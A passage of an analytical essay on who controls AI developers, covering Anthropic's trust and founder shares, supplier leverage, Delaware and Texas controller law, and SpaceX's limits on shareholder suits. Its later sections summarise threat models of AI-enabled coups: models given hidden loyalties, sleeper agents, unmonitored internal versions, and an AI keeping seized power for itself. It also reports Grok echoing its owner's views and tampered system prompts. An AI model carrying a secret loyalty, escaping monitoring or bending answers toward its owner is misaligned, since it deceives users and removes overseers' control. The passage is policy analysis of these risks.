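Dario Amodei would have extra influence in that situation. Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given him the permanent right to vote it, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Those votes matter little while Class F has a majority but could matter in a close vote among Class A shareholders.

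### Changing or abolishing the trust

The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust, loops found. They could convert Class T into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. Any override without the trustees' consent would therefore have to be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October. An earlier threshold for an override was reportedly 85%, but it may no longer apply, because the prospectus's cover summarises the trust's powers without mentioning an override or that number.

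The new founder share would change the effect of such a rule. If the threshold were 85% of general votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, which is about 70% of all Class A votes, or 87% of those cast if a fifth of Class A did not vote. The founders could not abolish the trust alone, but they could block anyone else from doing so, because all other shareholders together have less than half of the votes.

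If the threshold left out Class F shares, a large enough group of Class A shareholders could abolish the trust against the founders' wishes. Who can override the trust therefore depends on both the percentage required and which shares count towards it.

### How long the founders' majority lasts

A founder loses their part in Class F if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are dismissed for cause. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

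Reuters' account of an earlier draft refers to co-founders "or their successors", which suggests that others might be able to replace the founders. If so, Class F could last well beyond the careers of the original seven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. That seems broadly right if they leave without successors, since Class T has no end date. But the trust would still elect only a majority of the board, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors and decide ordinary resolutions.

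Each founder can donate 98% of their shares before any of this happens and still keep a say in Class F, Lichtenberg reported. At the offering price, a founder with 240 million shares had about $19.9 billion and would keep about $400 million after the donation. If all seven did this, together they would own about 0.2% of the company.

This makes it easier for founders to be generous, since they don't have to choose between charity and control. It is also an extreme case of the problem with small controlling stakes. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, a joint private benefit of $100 million would outweigh the founders' share of a company loss of up to $50 billion, ten times the limit at a 2% stake. Unlike Musk at SpaceX, Anthropic's founders would have to get such a decision past directors elected by the trust, so their small stake is less dangerous if those directors are willing to oppose them.

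### Whether the trust can stand up to the founders

Soon after Anthropic announced the trust, critics argued that it might be powerless. The company had not published the trust agreement, and shareholders could apparently overrule the trustees on terms outsiders could not check. Critics also worried about a provision, described by Morley and colleagues, that lets the company and some long-term shareholders enforce the agreement. This worry was probably exaggerated, because the provision appears to be a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break the rules. The complaint about secrecy was fair for three years, until Anthropic filed the agreement.

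The trust's record is mixed. By April 2026 it had chosen four of the seven directors:

- Jay Kreps, who had joined the board by 2024.
- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.
- Christopher Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors.
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The trust appointed Narasimhan on 14 April, and Kreps resigned in May, so the trust's appointees had a majority for at most seven weeks. Until at least late October, the board had a vacancy and was split evenly between three directors elected by the trust and three others. The charter let Dario Amodei break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

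The trustees left their board majority unfilled at a poor time, while the company was redesigning who controlled it. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the company was preparing extra voting rights for its founders. In September it asked shareholders to approve them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. A board with all four of the trust's directors might well have supported the plan too. The trustees may have been looking for the right person, since a good director for an AI developer is hard to find, but a body meant to act at critical moments should probably be able to fill a seat in five months.

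The trustees have also changed. Of the five who served in late 2023, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remained in October 2026. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had left in 2024 for a government post. Shah served with Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. This membership fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have experience with large institutions and serious risks, but none is best known for work on making AI safe. They may need Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

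#### The employees' vote

Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), based on TechCrunch's reading of the prospectus, describes one way this could happen. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes the person in it without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote.

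The trust can therefore choose only three of the seven directors without anyone else's approval. If the employees rejected its candidate for the designated seat, the board could split three to three. If the old tie-breaking rule still applies, Dario Amodei would have the deciding vote. The employees could also protect a designated director who had begun to side with the founders, as long as the trust had no cause to remove that director.

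This check works only if the nominating committee uses it. Boards normally choose their own committees, so a board with a majority loyal to the trust might appoint a committee that never refuses the trust's choices. But as a controlled company, Anthropic does not have to keep the founders off that committee.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its employees could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees have a more orderly way to take part in such a dispute, because their Class E shares carry votes. They could use those votes to resist trustees who had given in to political pressure or lost interest in the mission. They could also side with popular founders who wanted to release a risky model, especially if a delay would lower the value of their own stock. Employees who join a rival lose their Class E shares, which at least keeps a competitor's staff from voting.

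The trust can put three directors on the board whom the founders did not choose, and a fourth if the committee or the employees agree. But it would be weakest in a conflict like the one that removed OpenAI's board in 2023, in which the staff and the chief executive opposed the people meant to supervise them.

#### The company's defence of founder control

Anthropic's prospectus calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company can argue that the co-founders have worked together for years and that none of them can control Class F alone. It also warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. Its examples of restraint are the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the choice not to build image and video generators.

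Those examples are evidence that the founders will sometimes give up sales. They are weaker evidence that the founders need 50.1% of the votes, because the founders made both choices before Class F existed. Listed companies face more pressure from shareholders than private ones, so Class F could still help the founders make similar choices, such as delaying a training run, as Dario Amodei announced after the listing. But the trust already elected most directors and could have protected such decisions if the trustees agreed with them. Class F mainly adds protection for the founders' own judgement, even when the trust and outside shareholders both disagree with them.

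Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often that happens. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary by the trust. The trustees could use the commentary to make a disagreement public, though the company publishes the report and chooses what the rest covers.

### What suppliers can demand without votes

Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares. If either company sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to voting Class A shares, but Class A as a whole still holds 49.9% of the votes. The two companies' influence comes from the computing power and money they supply.

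Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, more than three times what it kept from the November share sales, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the board held back a new model for a year, Anthropic would still owe most of the rent while earning less. Anthropic is therefore under pressure to keep growing, regardless of who elects its directors.

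Some of the financing adds to that pressure. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Rijo found that Google can tie the later money to revenue targets, while Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published.

Suppose Google would pay Anthropic $10 billion for reaching a revenue target by December, and Anthropic could reach it only by releasing a new model in October. Delaying the release for three more months of testing would then cost Anthropic the $10 billion as well as the sales. The financing terms would make the delay expensive even if Google had no vote and no opinion about the model.

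The listing reduced this leverage. Zinner reported that Google bought about $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public, which cut the financing still available under the agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. The remaining $10 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic kept from the share sales, so losing it would hurt the company but not threaten it. Amazon's contracts also cap its stake in Anthropic at 12%.

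Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has a different kind of influence because it may become one of the company's biggest creditors. Under an agreement from March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash, which lets Anthropic postpone a large bill. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Notes issued during what the contract calls a breach period carry 13% interest, and the same note would then grow to about $1.9 billion. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

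Suppliers that own stock in Anthropic have a reason not to push it too hard, because they would lose money if it failed. But Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, and if chips became scarce, Google might earn more by keeping them for itself than it lost on its Anthropic shares. Anthropic's best protection is to buy from several suppliers, and two others, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed in late 2025 to invest $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. Still, Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars in leases, so it cannot change suppliers quickly, and neither the trust nor the founders' share gives it any power over the prices they charge.

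## Courts, state law and proposed limits on a controller

Outside shareholders cannot outvote Musk at SpaceX or the founders at Anthropic. They can still sue on the company's behalf, sue over misleading disclosures, make proposals or sell their shares. State law and company bylaws determine how useful these lawsuits and proposals are, and SpaceX has restricted them all.

### What outvoted shareholders can do

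Shareholders usually respond to an unfair deal between a company and its controller with a derivative suit. A small shareholder gains almost nothing directly by winning one, so lawyers who expect a fee if they win often organise them. This helps explain why small shareholders can afford to sue and why companies complain about these suits.

In a securities suit, investors seek compensation for their own losses. Section 11 of the federal Securities Act lets buyers sue over a false statement or important omission in a company's offering documents, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. But they must trace their shares to that offering, which becomes practically impossible once early investors' older shares trade alongside the new ones, because the settlement system pools them. The Council of Institutional Investors objected that SpaceX would let many early investors start selling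 within two to three months of the listing, instead of the usual six. People who bought later could still sue for fraud under another federal law, but they would have to prove that SpaceX misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Neither kind of claim does much about a conflict that the company has disclosed, as SpaceX disclosed Musk's right to compete with it.

Selling shares protects an investor from later losses, but the price may already have fallen, and an index fund normally has to keep a company's shares while they are in its index. Investors have more leverage before a company goes public. The office-rental company WeWork withdrew its share sale in 2019 after investors objected to its founder's extra votes and his dealings with the company, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Three Layer Cake*. But WeWork was also losing a lot of money, and SpaceX raised $75 billion despite similar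 complaints.

### How Delaware reviews a controller's deal

Suppose the controller of a Delaware AI developer sells the company a data centre for $5 billion, and a shareholder thinks it is worth $3 billion. Because the controller is on both sides of the deal, a court would traditionally make the controller prove "entire fairness". Musk passed that test when shareholders challenged Tesla's purchase of SolarCity.

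A controller could avoid a court's review of a deal's fairness by giving a special committee the power to reject the deal and also putting it to a vote of shareholders without a conflict. If the controller used only one of these protections, the court still examined fairness, but the shareholder who sued had to prove that the deal was unfair. In 2024 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that this approach covered all of a controller's conflicted deals, not just buyouts of the other shareholders.

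Delaware's legislature changed the rule in March 2025 with a law known as SB 21. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that most deals with a controller now need only one of two protections, approval by a board committee or by disinterested shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the committee needs at least two directors whom the board considers disinterested. They must know the important facts, have the power to negotiate and reject the deal, and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Approval by disinterested shareholders requires a majority of the votes they cast. A controller who uses neither protection can still defend the deal as fair. Deals that take a company private need both protections or proof of fairness.

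In the data centre example, the shareholder would now have to discredit the committee before a court considered the price. This is hard at a listed company, because the court presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules. The shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise, and the controller having put the director on the board is not enough. SB 21 also narrowed the internal records that shareholders can demand, which makes such facts harder to find.

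SB 21 also introduced the one-third minimum for controlling stockholders. A Delaware judge had found that Musk controlled Tesla when it set his 2018 pay, although his 22% stake would have fallen below that minimum. Some law professors argue that the older case law still applies to people like him, a view that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls "jaw-dropping". If the professors are right, a controller with 22% would need both protections, while one with 60% would need only one. Courts will probably reject such an odd result.

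The OpenAI Foundation meets the definition of a controlling stockholder because it appoints OpenAI's whole board. The foundation might struggle to use a committee to protect a deal with the company, because the two boards share so many members. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders' jointly held company probably both count as controllers.

#### The ruling on SB 21

The case that tested SB 21 involved Clearway Energy, which bought assets worth $117 million in a deal with its controlling shareholder (Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*). A shareholder, Thomas Rutledge, claimed that Clearway had paid too much. A committee had approved the purchase, but the other shareholders had not voted on it, so SB 21 could protect the deal even though the older rule would not have. Rutledge argued that the law unconstitutionally reduced the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already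 had.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear these cases, although SB 21 limited the remedies it could give. The legislature had set similar limits before, for example by letting companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. The justices also accepted that SB 21 covers older deals, because the legislature had made that intention clear. The law exempts only lawsuits that were pending or finished by 17 February 2025.

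The court decided whether Delaware could pass the law, not whether the law protects shareholders well. In *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections for Controlling-Stockholder Transactions*, Porter expects shareholders who challenge a controller's deal to have "a much steeper hill to climb".

### The Texas rules

Texas protects directors, including those of SpaceX and Tesla, more strongly. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business Organizations Code*, anyone suing directors over a listed company's conflicted deal must prove something as serious as fraud, even if neither disinterested directors nor shareholders approved the deal.

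The code also lets shareholders approve a director's conflicted deal, and it does not require those shareholders to be disinterested. Musk could therefore argue that his 82% of the votes can approve a deal between SpaceX and himself, if shareholders know the important facts and the vote is in good faith. A court might decide that a vote he controls is not in good faith.

A Texas company can ask a court to rule in advance that a committee's members are independent. Other shareholders receive notice and can take part, so the hearing could expose a weak committee before it approves anything. But the company proposes the lawyer who represents those shareholders. The ruling can also cover deals that nobody had planned when the court made it, and it stands unless someone finds relevant facts that the court did not have.

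#### The 3% minimum for derivative suits

Delaware lets a shareholder with a single share bring a derivative suit. Since May 2025, listed Texas companies have been able to require shareholders to hold up to 3% of the shares before bringing one. Tesla adopted the 3% threshold that month, and SpaceX also uses it. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, according to the law firm Sidley.

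Fortune reported that Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion on 3 June 2026. The 3% stake needed to sue was therefore worth about $48 billion at Tesla, and $53 billion at SpaceX's offering price. Norway's oil fund held about 1.1% of Tesla, so it would have needed two other shareholders with stakes of the same size to join it. A fund with 1% of SpaceX could not sue alone, even though its share of a $10 billion loss would be $100 million.

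Even shareholders with 3% must first ask the company to act and normally wait 90 days for an answer. If disinterested directors then decide, in good faith and after a reasonable inquiry, that a lawsuit is not in the company's interest, the court must dismiss the suit when the company asks.

In March 2026, a federal court in Texas enforced a 3% minimum shareholding for derivative suits in a case against the directors of Southwest Airlines. Vladimir Gusinsky had sued after the airline stopped carrying bags for free, a change its executives had once expected to cost about $300 million a year. He owned 100 of roughly 491 million shares and would have needed about 14.7 million, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026).

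Gusinsky had written to the board the month before Texas passed the law, but the court held that only a filed lawsuit counted. He also argued that the directors had breached their duty by adopting the minimum ownership rule. The court found this argument circular, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court upholds law allowing Texas companies to set minimum ownership requirement* (2026), because directors owe that duty to the company and a shareholder can enforce it only through a derivative suit, which the rule had blocked.

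Directors can therefore adopt the threshold after someone threatens to sue them, and that person has almost no way to challenge their motives. The pension funds that sued over xAI in Delaware could face the same obstacle if they have to start again in Texas. However, Texas state courts do not have to follow the federal ruling, which involved a complaint about baggage fees and was not a hard test of the threshold. A judge might be more sceptical if a controller used the threshold to block a lawsuit over a deal that profited him.

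#### Limits on proposals

*New Texas Law Applicable to "Nationally Listed Corporations" Sets Forth Heightened Requirements* (Speck, Meskill and Leitch, 2025) explains that Texas's conditions for shareholder proposals apply only to companies that choose them. SpaceX chose them. The Texas code sets the minimum holding at either $1 million of shares or 3% of the voting shares, but SpaceX's summary of its bylaws mentions only 3%. If the bylaws leave out the $1 million option, the minimum rises to about $53 billion. This may be legal, because the code makes its conditions subject to a company's own documents. SpaceX told investors before the listing that nobody had yet challenged the provision in court.

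The other condition is that a shareholder must solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. Cape Fear Advisors describes this as mathematically impossible without Musk's cooperation, but the shareholder only has to ask for his support, not get it. The 3% minimum is therefore the real barrier. Neither condition applies to nominating directors, though Musk's votes would decide the election.

#### The Business Court, arbitration and class actions

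SpaceX's bylaws send nearly all shareholder disputes, including federal securities claims, to the Texas Business Court, which opened in September 2024. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration. Shareholders may not sue as a group, and anyone who buys a share gives up the right to a jury. Cape Fear Advisors did not find this combination of restrictions at Alphabet, Meta or the social media company Snap.

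The ban on class actions probably matters most. Suppose 50,000 investors each lose $2,000 because of a false statement, and a lawsuit costs $5 million. A joint suit for $100 million would be worth bringing, but an investor suing alone would have to spend far more than $2,000 to recover $2,000. SpaceX acknowledged that an individual claim could cost more than the investor might recover. In *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*, Ervine (2026) expects SpaceX's terms to prevent or discourage most state and federal suits.

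It is unclear whether courts will enforce SpaceX's arbitration requirement and ban on class actions. Congress gave federal courts exclusive power over claims under the Securities Exchange Act, the basis of most investor fraud suits, and SpaceX admits that the law on moving such claims elsewhere is unsettled. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* were certain that someone would challenge the terms. They also warned that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations, in which case the class-action ban might be expensive for the company too. A Delaware judge has enforced Tesla's bylaw sending derivative suits to Texas, but that bylaw did not force shareholders into arbitration.

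### The defence of these rules and the Council's objections

A shareholder with a trivial stake can sue at little personal cost, while the company has to pay lawyers and its executives lose time. Directors may settle a weak case because settling is cheaper than winning. DLA Piper describes the 3% rule as a way to deter such opportunistic suits. With clear rules, directors also know before they sign a deal what they must do to protect it.

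But a small shareholder can have a strong claim. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he won his case against Musk's pay award at trial. Texas already has ways to filter out bad claims, including the review by disinterested directors. A court can also make shareholders pay the other side's costs if they sued without reasonable cause. The 3% rule filters claims by the wealth of the person suing, and the minimum stake rises with the company's value. At a company worth $1 billion, it would be $30 million.

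The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include pension funds and other institutions with about $5.2 trillion in assets, objected in a letter to SpaceX on 9 June 2026. Officials from public funds in New York, Maryland, Illinois and other states also signed. They asked SpaceX to drop its arbitration clause, its bans on class actions and juries, and its 3% rules. They also asked for one vote per share or, failing that, an end to unequal voting rights after seven years, as well as a substantially independent board and independent review of deals with Musk's other companies. The signatories accepted that founder-led companies can create a lot of value. SpaceX priced its shares two days after the letter and kept the unequal voting rights and limits on lawsuits.

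SpaceX has weakened both its shareholders' voting power and their recourse to the courts. The Council was right to worry about this combination, because shareholders who have almost no say in electing directors depend more on the courts.

One vote per share would have changed less at SpaceX than the Council might have hoped. With about 46% of the shares, Musk could still have won a vote unless holders of more than 85% of the other shares opposed him. The board would have gained the power to dismiss him, but he could probably have replaced the directors at the next election. Dropping the limits on lawsuits would have given outside shareholders more protection straight away.

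### Proposed limits

| Limit | Who could adopt it | Would it bind existing companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-year sunset | A company, the stock exchanges or Congress | The Council's proposal to exchanges covers new listings |
| Stricter listing rules | Stock exchanges, with the regulator's approval | They could, but exchanges may exempt companies already listed |
| Exclusion from indexes | Index providers | Only if the provider removes current members |
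| Votes by unaffiliated holders | A board, a state legislature or Congress | Yes, if a law covers their future deals |
| Ban on shared directors | Congress, which has already banned some | Yes |
| Duties under AI law | State, national and foreign lawmakers | Yes, including private companies |

A seven-year sunset fits the research on dual-class companies fairly well, since their early premium tends to disappear within about five years. Under the Council's version, shareholders could keep the extra votes in place if each class agreed, so a founder who still had outside investors' confidence could retain them. The rule would most affect founders with small stakes. If Meta moved to one vote per share, Zuckerberg's voting power would fall from 60.8% to about 13.5%. Musk could still have more than 40% of SpaceX's votes in 2033 if he kept his shares and the company issued few new ones.

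A badly written sunset on extra voting rights could also remove useful checks on founders. A strict rule of one vote per share would end the power of Anthropic's trust as well as that of its founders. If OpenAI listed its shares, such a rule could also end its foundation's right to appoint the board. A rule for AI developers should treat a founder's extra votes differently from those of a body meant to supervise the founder.

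The Council has petitioned Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange to require sunsets, and it has drafted a federal bill with the same aim. The exchanges compete for listings, so neither has much reason to act alone. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission had exceeded its powers by imposing a voting-rights rule on them. Congress is therefore the more reliable route. The commission has more influence over arbitration clauses, which it stopped resisting in September 2025. Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses* calls on the commission to change that policy.

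Index providers can discourage dual-class shares without legislation. In 2017 S&P Dow Jones Indices barred new dual-class companies from its main American indexes but exempted existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook. It dropped the ban in 2023. Index funds do not have to buy shares in excluded companies, which might persuade a founder who badly needs money to accept terms that are better for investors. But savers in those funds would miss any gains, and founders who can easily find other buyers could ignore the exclusion.

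Requiring a vote by unaffiliated shareholders is a narrower remedy. The founder would still run the company but could not use their own votes to approve the company's deals with them. SB 21 shows that a legislature can easily change the rules for existing companies, but Delaware and Texas have both used that power to help controllers. A state that required the vote might lose companies to one that did not. If Musk started an AI project elsewhere, unaffiliated shareholders would have nothing to approve, and neither would Tesla's audit committee.

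Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a federal antitrust law, already bars one person from being a director or officer of two large competing companies, unless their competing sales are small. Tesla and SpaceX mostly sell different things, so Musk's two jobs may be lawful now, but that could change if both companies sold robots or AI office workers. Congress could write a stricter ban for frontier developers. A stricter ban would make it harder for one person to run two rivals, but a controller could still own both and choose other people as directors. It would also give Musk another reason to merge Tesla with SpaceX, since a merged company has only one board.

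AI laws can impose duties on a developer regardless of who owns it. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. These duties can protect the public directly, whereas shareholder suits address harm to the company or its investors. But SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

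AI law could also help shareholders hold directors to account. A knowing violation of law is one of the few grounds on which they can sue a listed Texas company's directors. If a statute required a particular safety test and SpaceX's board knowingly released a model without it, a shareholder would have a much better claim than one who simply thought the release was reckless. The shareholder would still need to hold 3% of the company to sue.

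## What an owner's control does to the direction of AI

Most rules on controlling shareholders protect other investors from losing money. They do little for people who own no shares in an AI developer but get information from its models, compete with them for work, or could one day face weapons that run on them.

The owner of a supermarket chain has power over staff and customers too, but needs thousands of people to carry out each decision, and some of them may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this restraint. They think one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, even an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects.

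### The argument that AI companies are different

The argument is about AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025. Such systems would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Some parts of the argument could be right even if others are wrong.

Leaders currently depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and engineers can resign or tell a journalist what they saw. If AI systems did the same work and obeyed one person, that person would not have to persuade anyone. Davidson and colleagues think a leader could end up with such systems without planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse legal but unethical instructions, but managers argue that this would harm productivity.

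OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave, because the company could not run without them. That threat would be much weaker at a company that could keep improving its models without most of its researchers. Anthropic still needed its people in November 2026, when it was moving more than 100 of them from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI was a large part of the reason (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

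Davidson and colleagues also argue that a developer could make a model secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive could order obedient AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then build it into their successors. Some of those might eventually run military systems. Researchers have already made "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. However, Davidson and colleagues accept that adding a hidden loyalty to a prominent model without coworkers noticing would have been very difficult in 2025. Auditors could measure the danger by having one team plant a loyalty and another try to find it. They would be at a disadvantage if the developer had much better AI or withheld its training data.

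A few people might also have sole access to the strongest systems. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months would matter far more if AI made research much faster. Within a company, the chief executive could demand a version with no restrictions or monitoring. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a single project. Sole access is less likely if several companies have similarly capable models and many employees can use each company's best one.

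Someone with a loyal and uniquely powerful model would still have to use it to take control of a country. They could give orders to an automated army, hack it, or secretly build weapons of their own. They could also use AI for advice and propaganda in a more traditional seizure of power. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters kept other units from intervening. Governments have a lot of influence over this risk, because they can buy their army's AI from several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one supplier to take control of the army.

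These developments could make one another more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a coup required four developments, each with a 30% chance. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If the first raised the chance of each of the others to 60%, the chance of all four would be 0.3 × 0.6³, or 6.5%. Some routes to a coup would not need every development.

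Share ownership plays a fairly small role here. A hired chief executive with no shares could give the same orders as a founder. Extra votes matter mainly because they make it harder for a board to intervene. Alphabet's directors could dismiss Sundar Pichai over a hidden loyalty in Gemini, though they would have to discover it first. SpaceX's directors could not dismiss Musk over one in Grok. The main recommendations in *AI-Enabled Coups* include audits for secret loyalties, security that even senior executives cannot bypass, and access to powerful AI for several independent groups. They do not mention shareholder votes.

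In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter said that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power for itself. That would be worse for the public, but the risk gives a plotter who doubts their AI a selfish reason not to try.

### The case for a secure founder

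If founders lost control, it might pass to ordinary shareholders rather than the public, and those shareholders might want faster releases and higher profits. Amodei warned in the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom on safety. A founder whom investors cannot dismiss is freer to give up sales for the sake of caution.

That freedom protects a reckless founder just as much, so the argument depends on founders caring more about the risks than shareholders do. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) provides a little evidence that they do, reporting that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

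An owner who is safe from shareholders still faces competitors, governments and staff. Customers can switch to another chatbot, and as long as several companies have similar models, no owner has sole access to the best AI. Employees have also organised across companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 of them signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI research. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

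The signatories also wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Competition therefore limits what an owner can do with AI, but it also discourages caution. A LessWrong commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) explained why a worried developer might keep going. If its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when they develop it quickly, but only a 60% chance when a rival does, they would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

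But every founder can reason this way. Suppose four founders each see an 80% chance of a good outcome if they lead and a 60% chance if one of the others does. All four will continue, even if they agree that slowing down together would raise the chance to 90%. In 2017 Musk feared an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, while his OpenAI co-founders feared one under Musk.

Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that this works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy also makes others race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

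### Changes to what Grok tells people

Grok follows a system prompt, standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation. Someone changed it early on 14 May 2025, and Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on X, even when users asked about a picture of a dog or a baseball player's performance, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Musk had repeatedly promoted the same conspiracy theory.

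xAI called the change "unauthorized" and said it had bypassed the company's normal review, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. The reviewers should have stopped the change but apparently never saw it. On xAI's account, this was a failure of internal security that could have happened under any share structure. An employee may have wanted to please Musk, or Musk may have known about the change, but xAI's statement provides no way to tell.

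In February xAI had admitted to a similar incident, in which someone changed Grok's instructions to stop it from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Grok's answers on the subject stayed milder even after xAI removed the instructions.

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring. Published prompts make some kinds of interference easier to spot, but they don't reveal changes a company makes by retraining the model. Users noticed the May change the same day because it was so clumsy. A model that gave slightly slanted answers only to political questions would have been much harder to notice.

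#### Searching for the owner's opinion

In July 2025, the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

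Nobody seems to have instructed Grok to consult Musk's views. The system prompt did not mention him, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok had information that it was built by xAI, which Musk owned, and used his views as a guide to its own. When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison without consulting Musk's views.

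xAI confirmed much of this explanation on 15 July and told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis. It had already said that copying its owner's views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). xAI could have caught the problem by testing the model with political questions before releasing it.

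Musk's votes had no direct role, but his ownership probably did, because it gave the model a basis for associating its answers with his views. The case suggests that a model's answers could come to favour its owner without anyone intending it. This tendency was easy to detect because Grok displayed its searches, but it would be harder to find in a model that had learned Musk's opinions in training and did not look them up.

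#### An answer changed by morning

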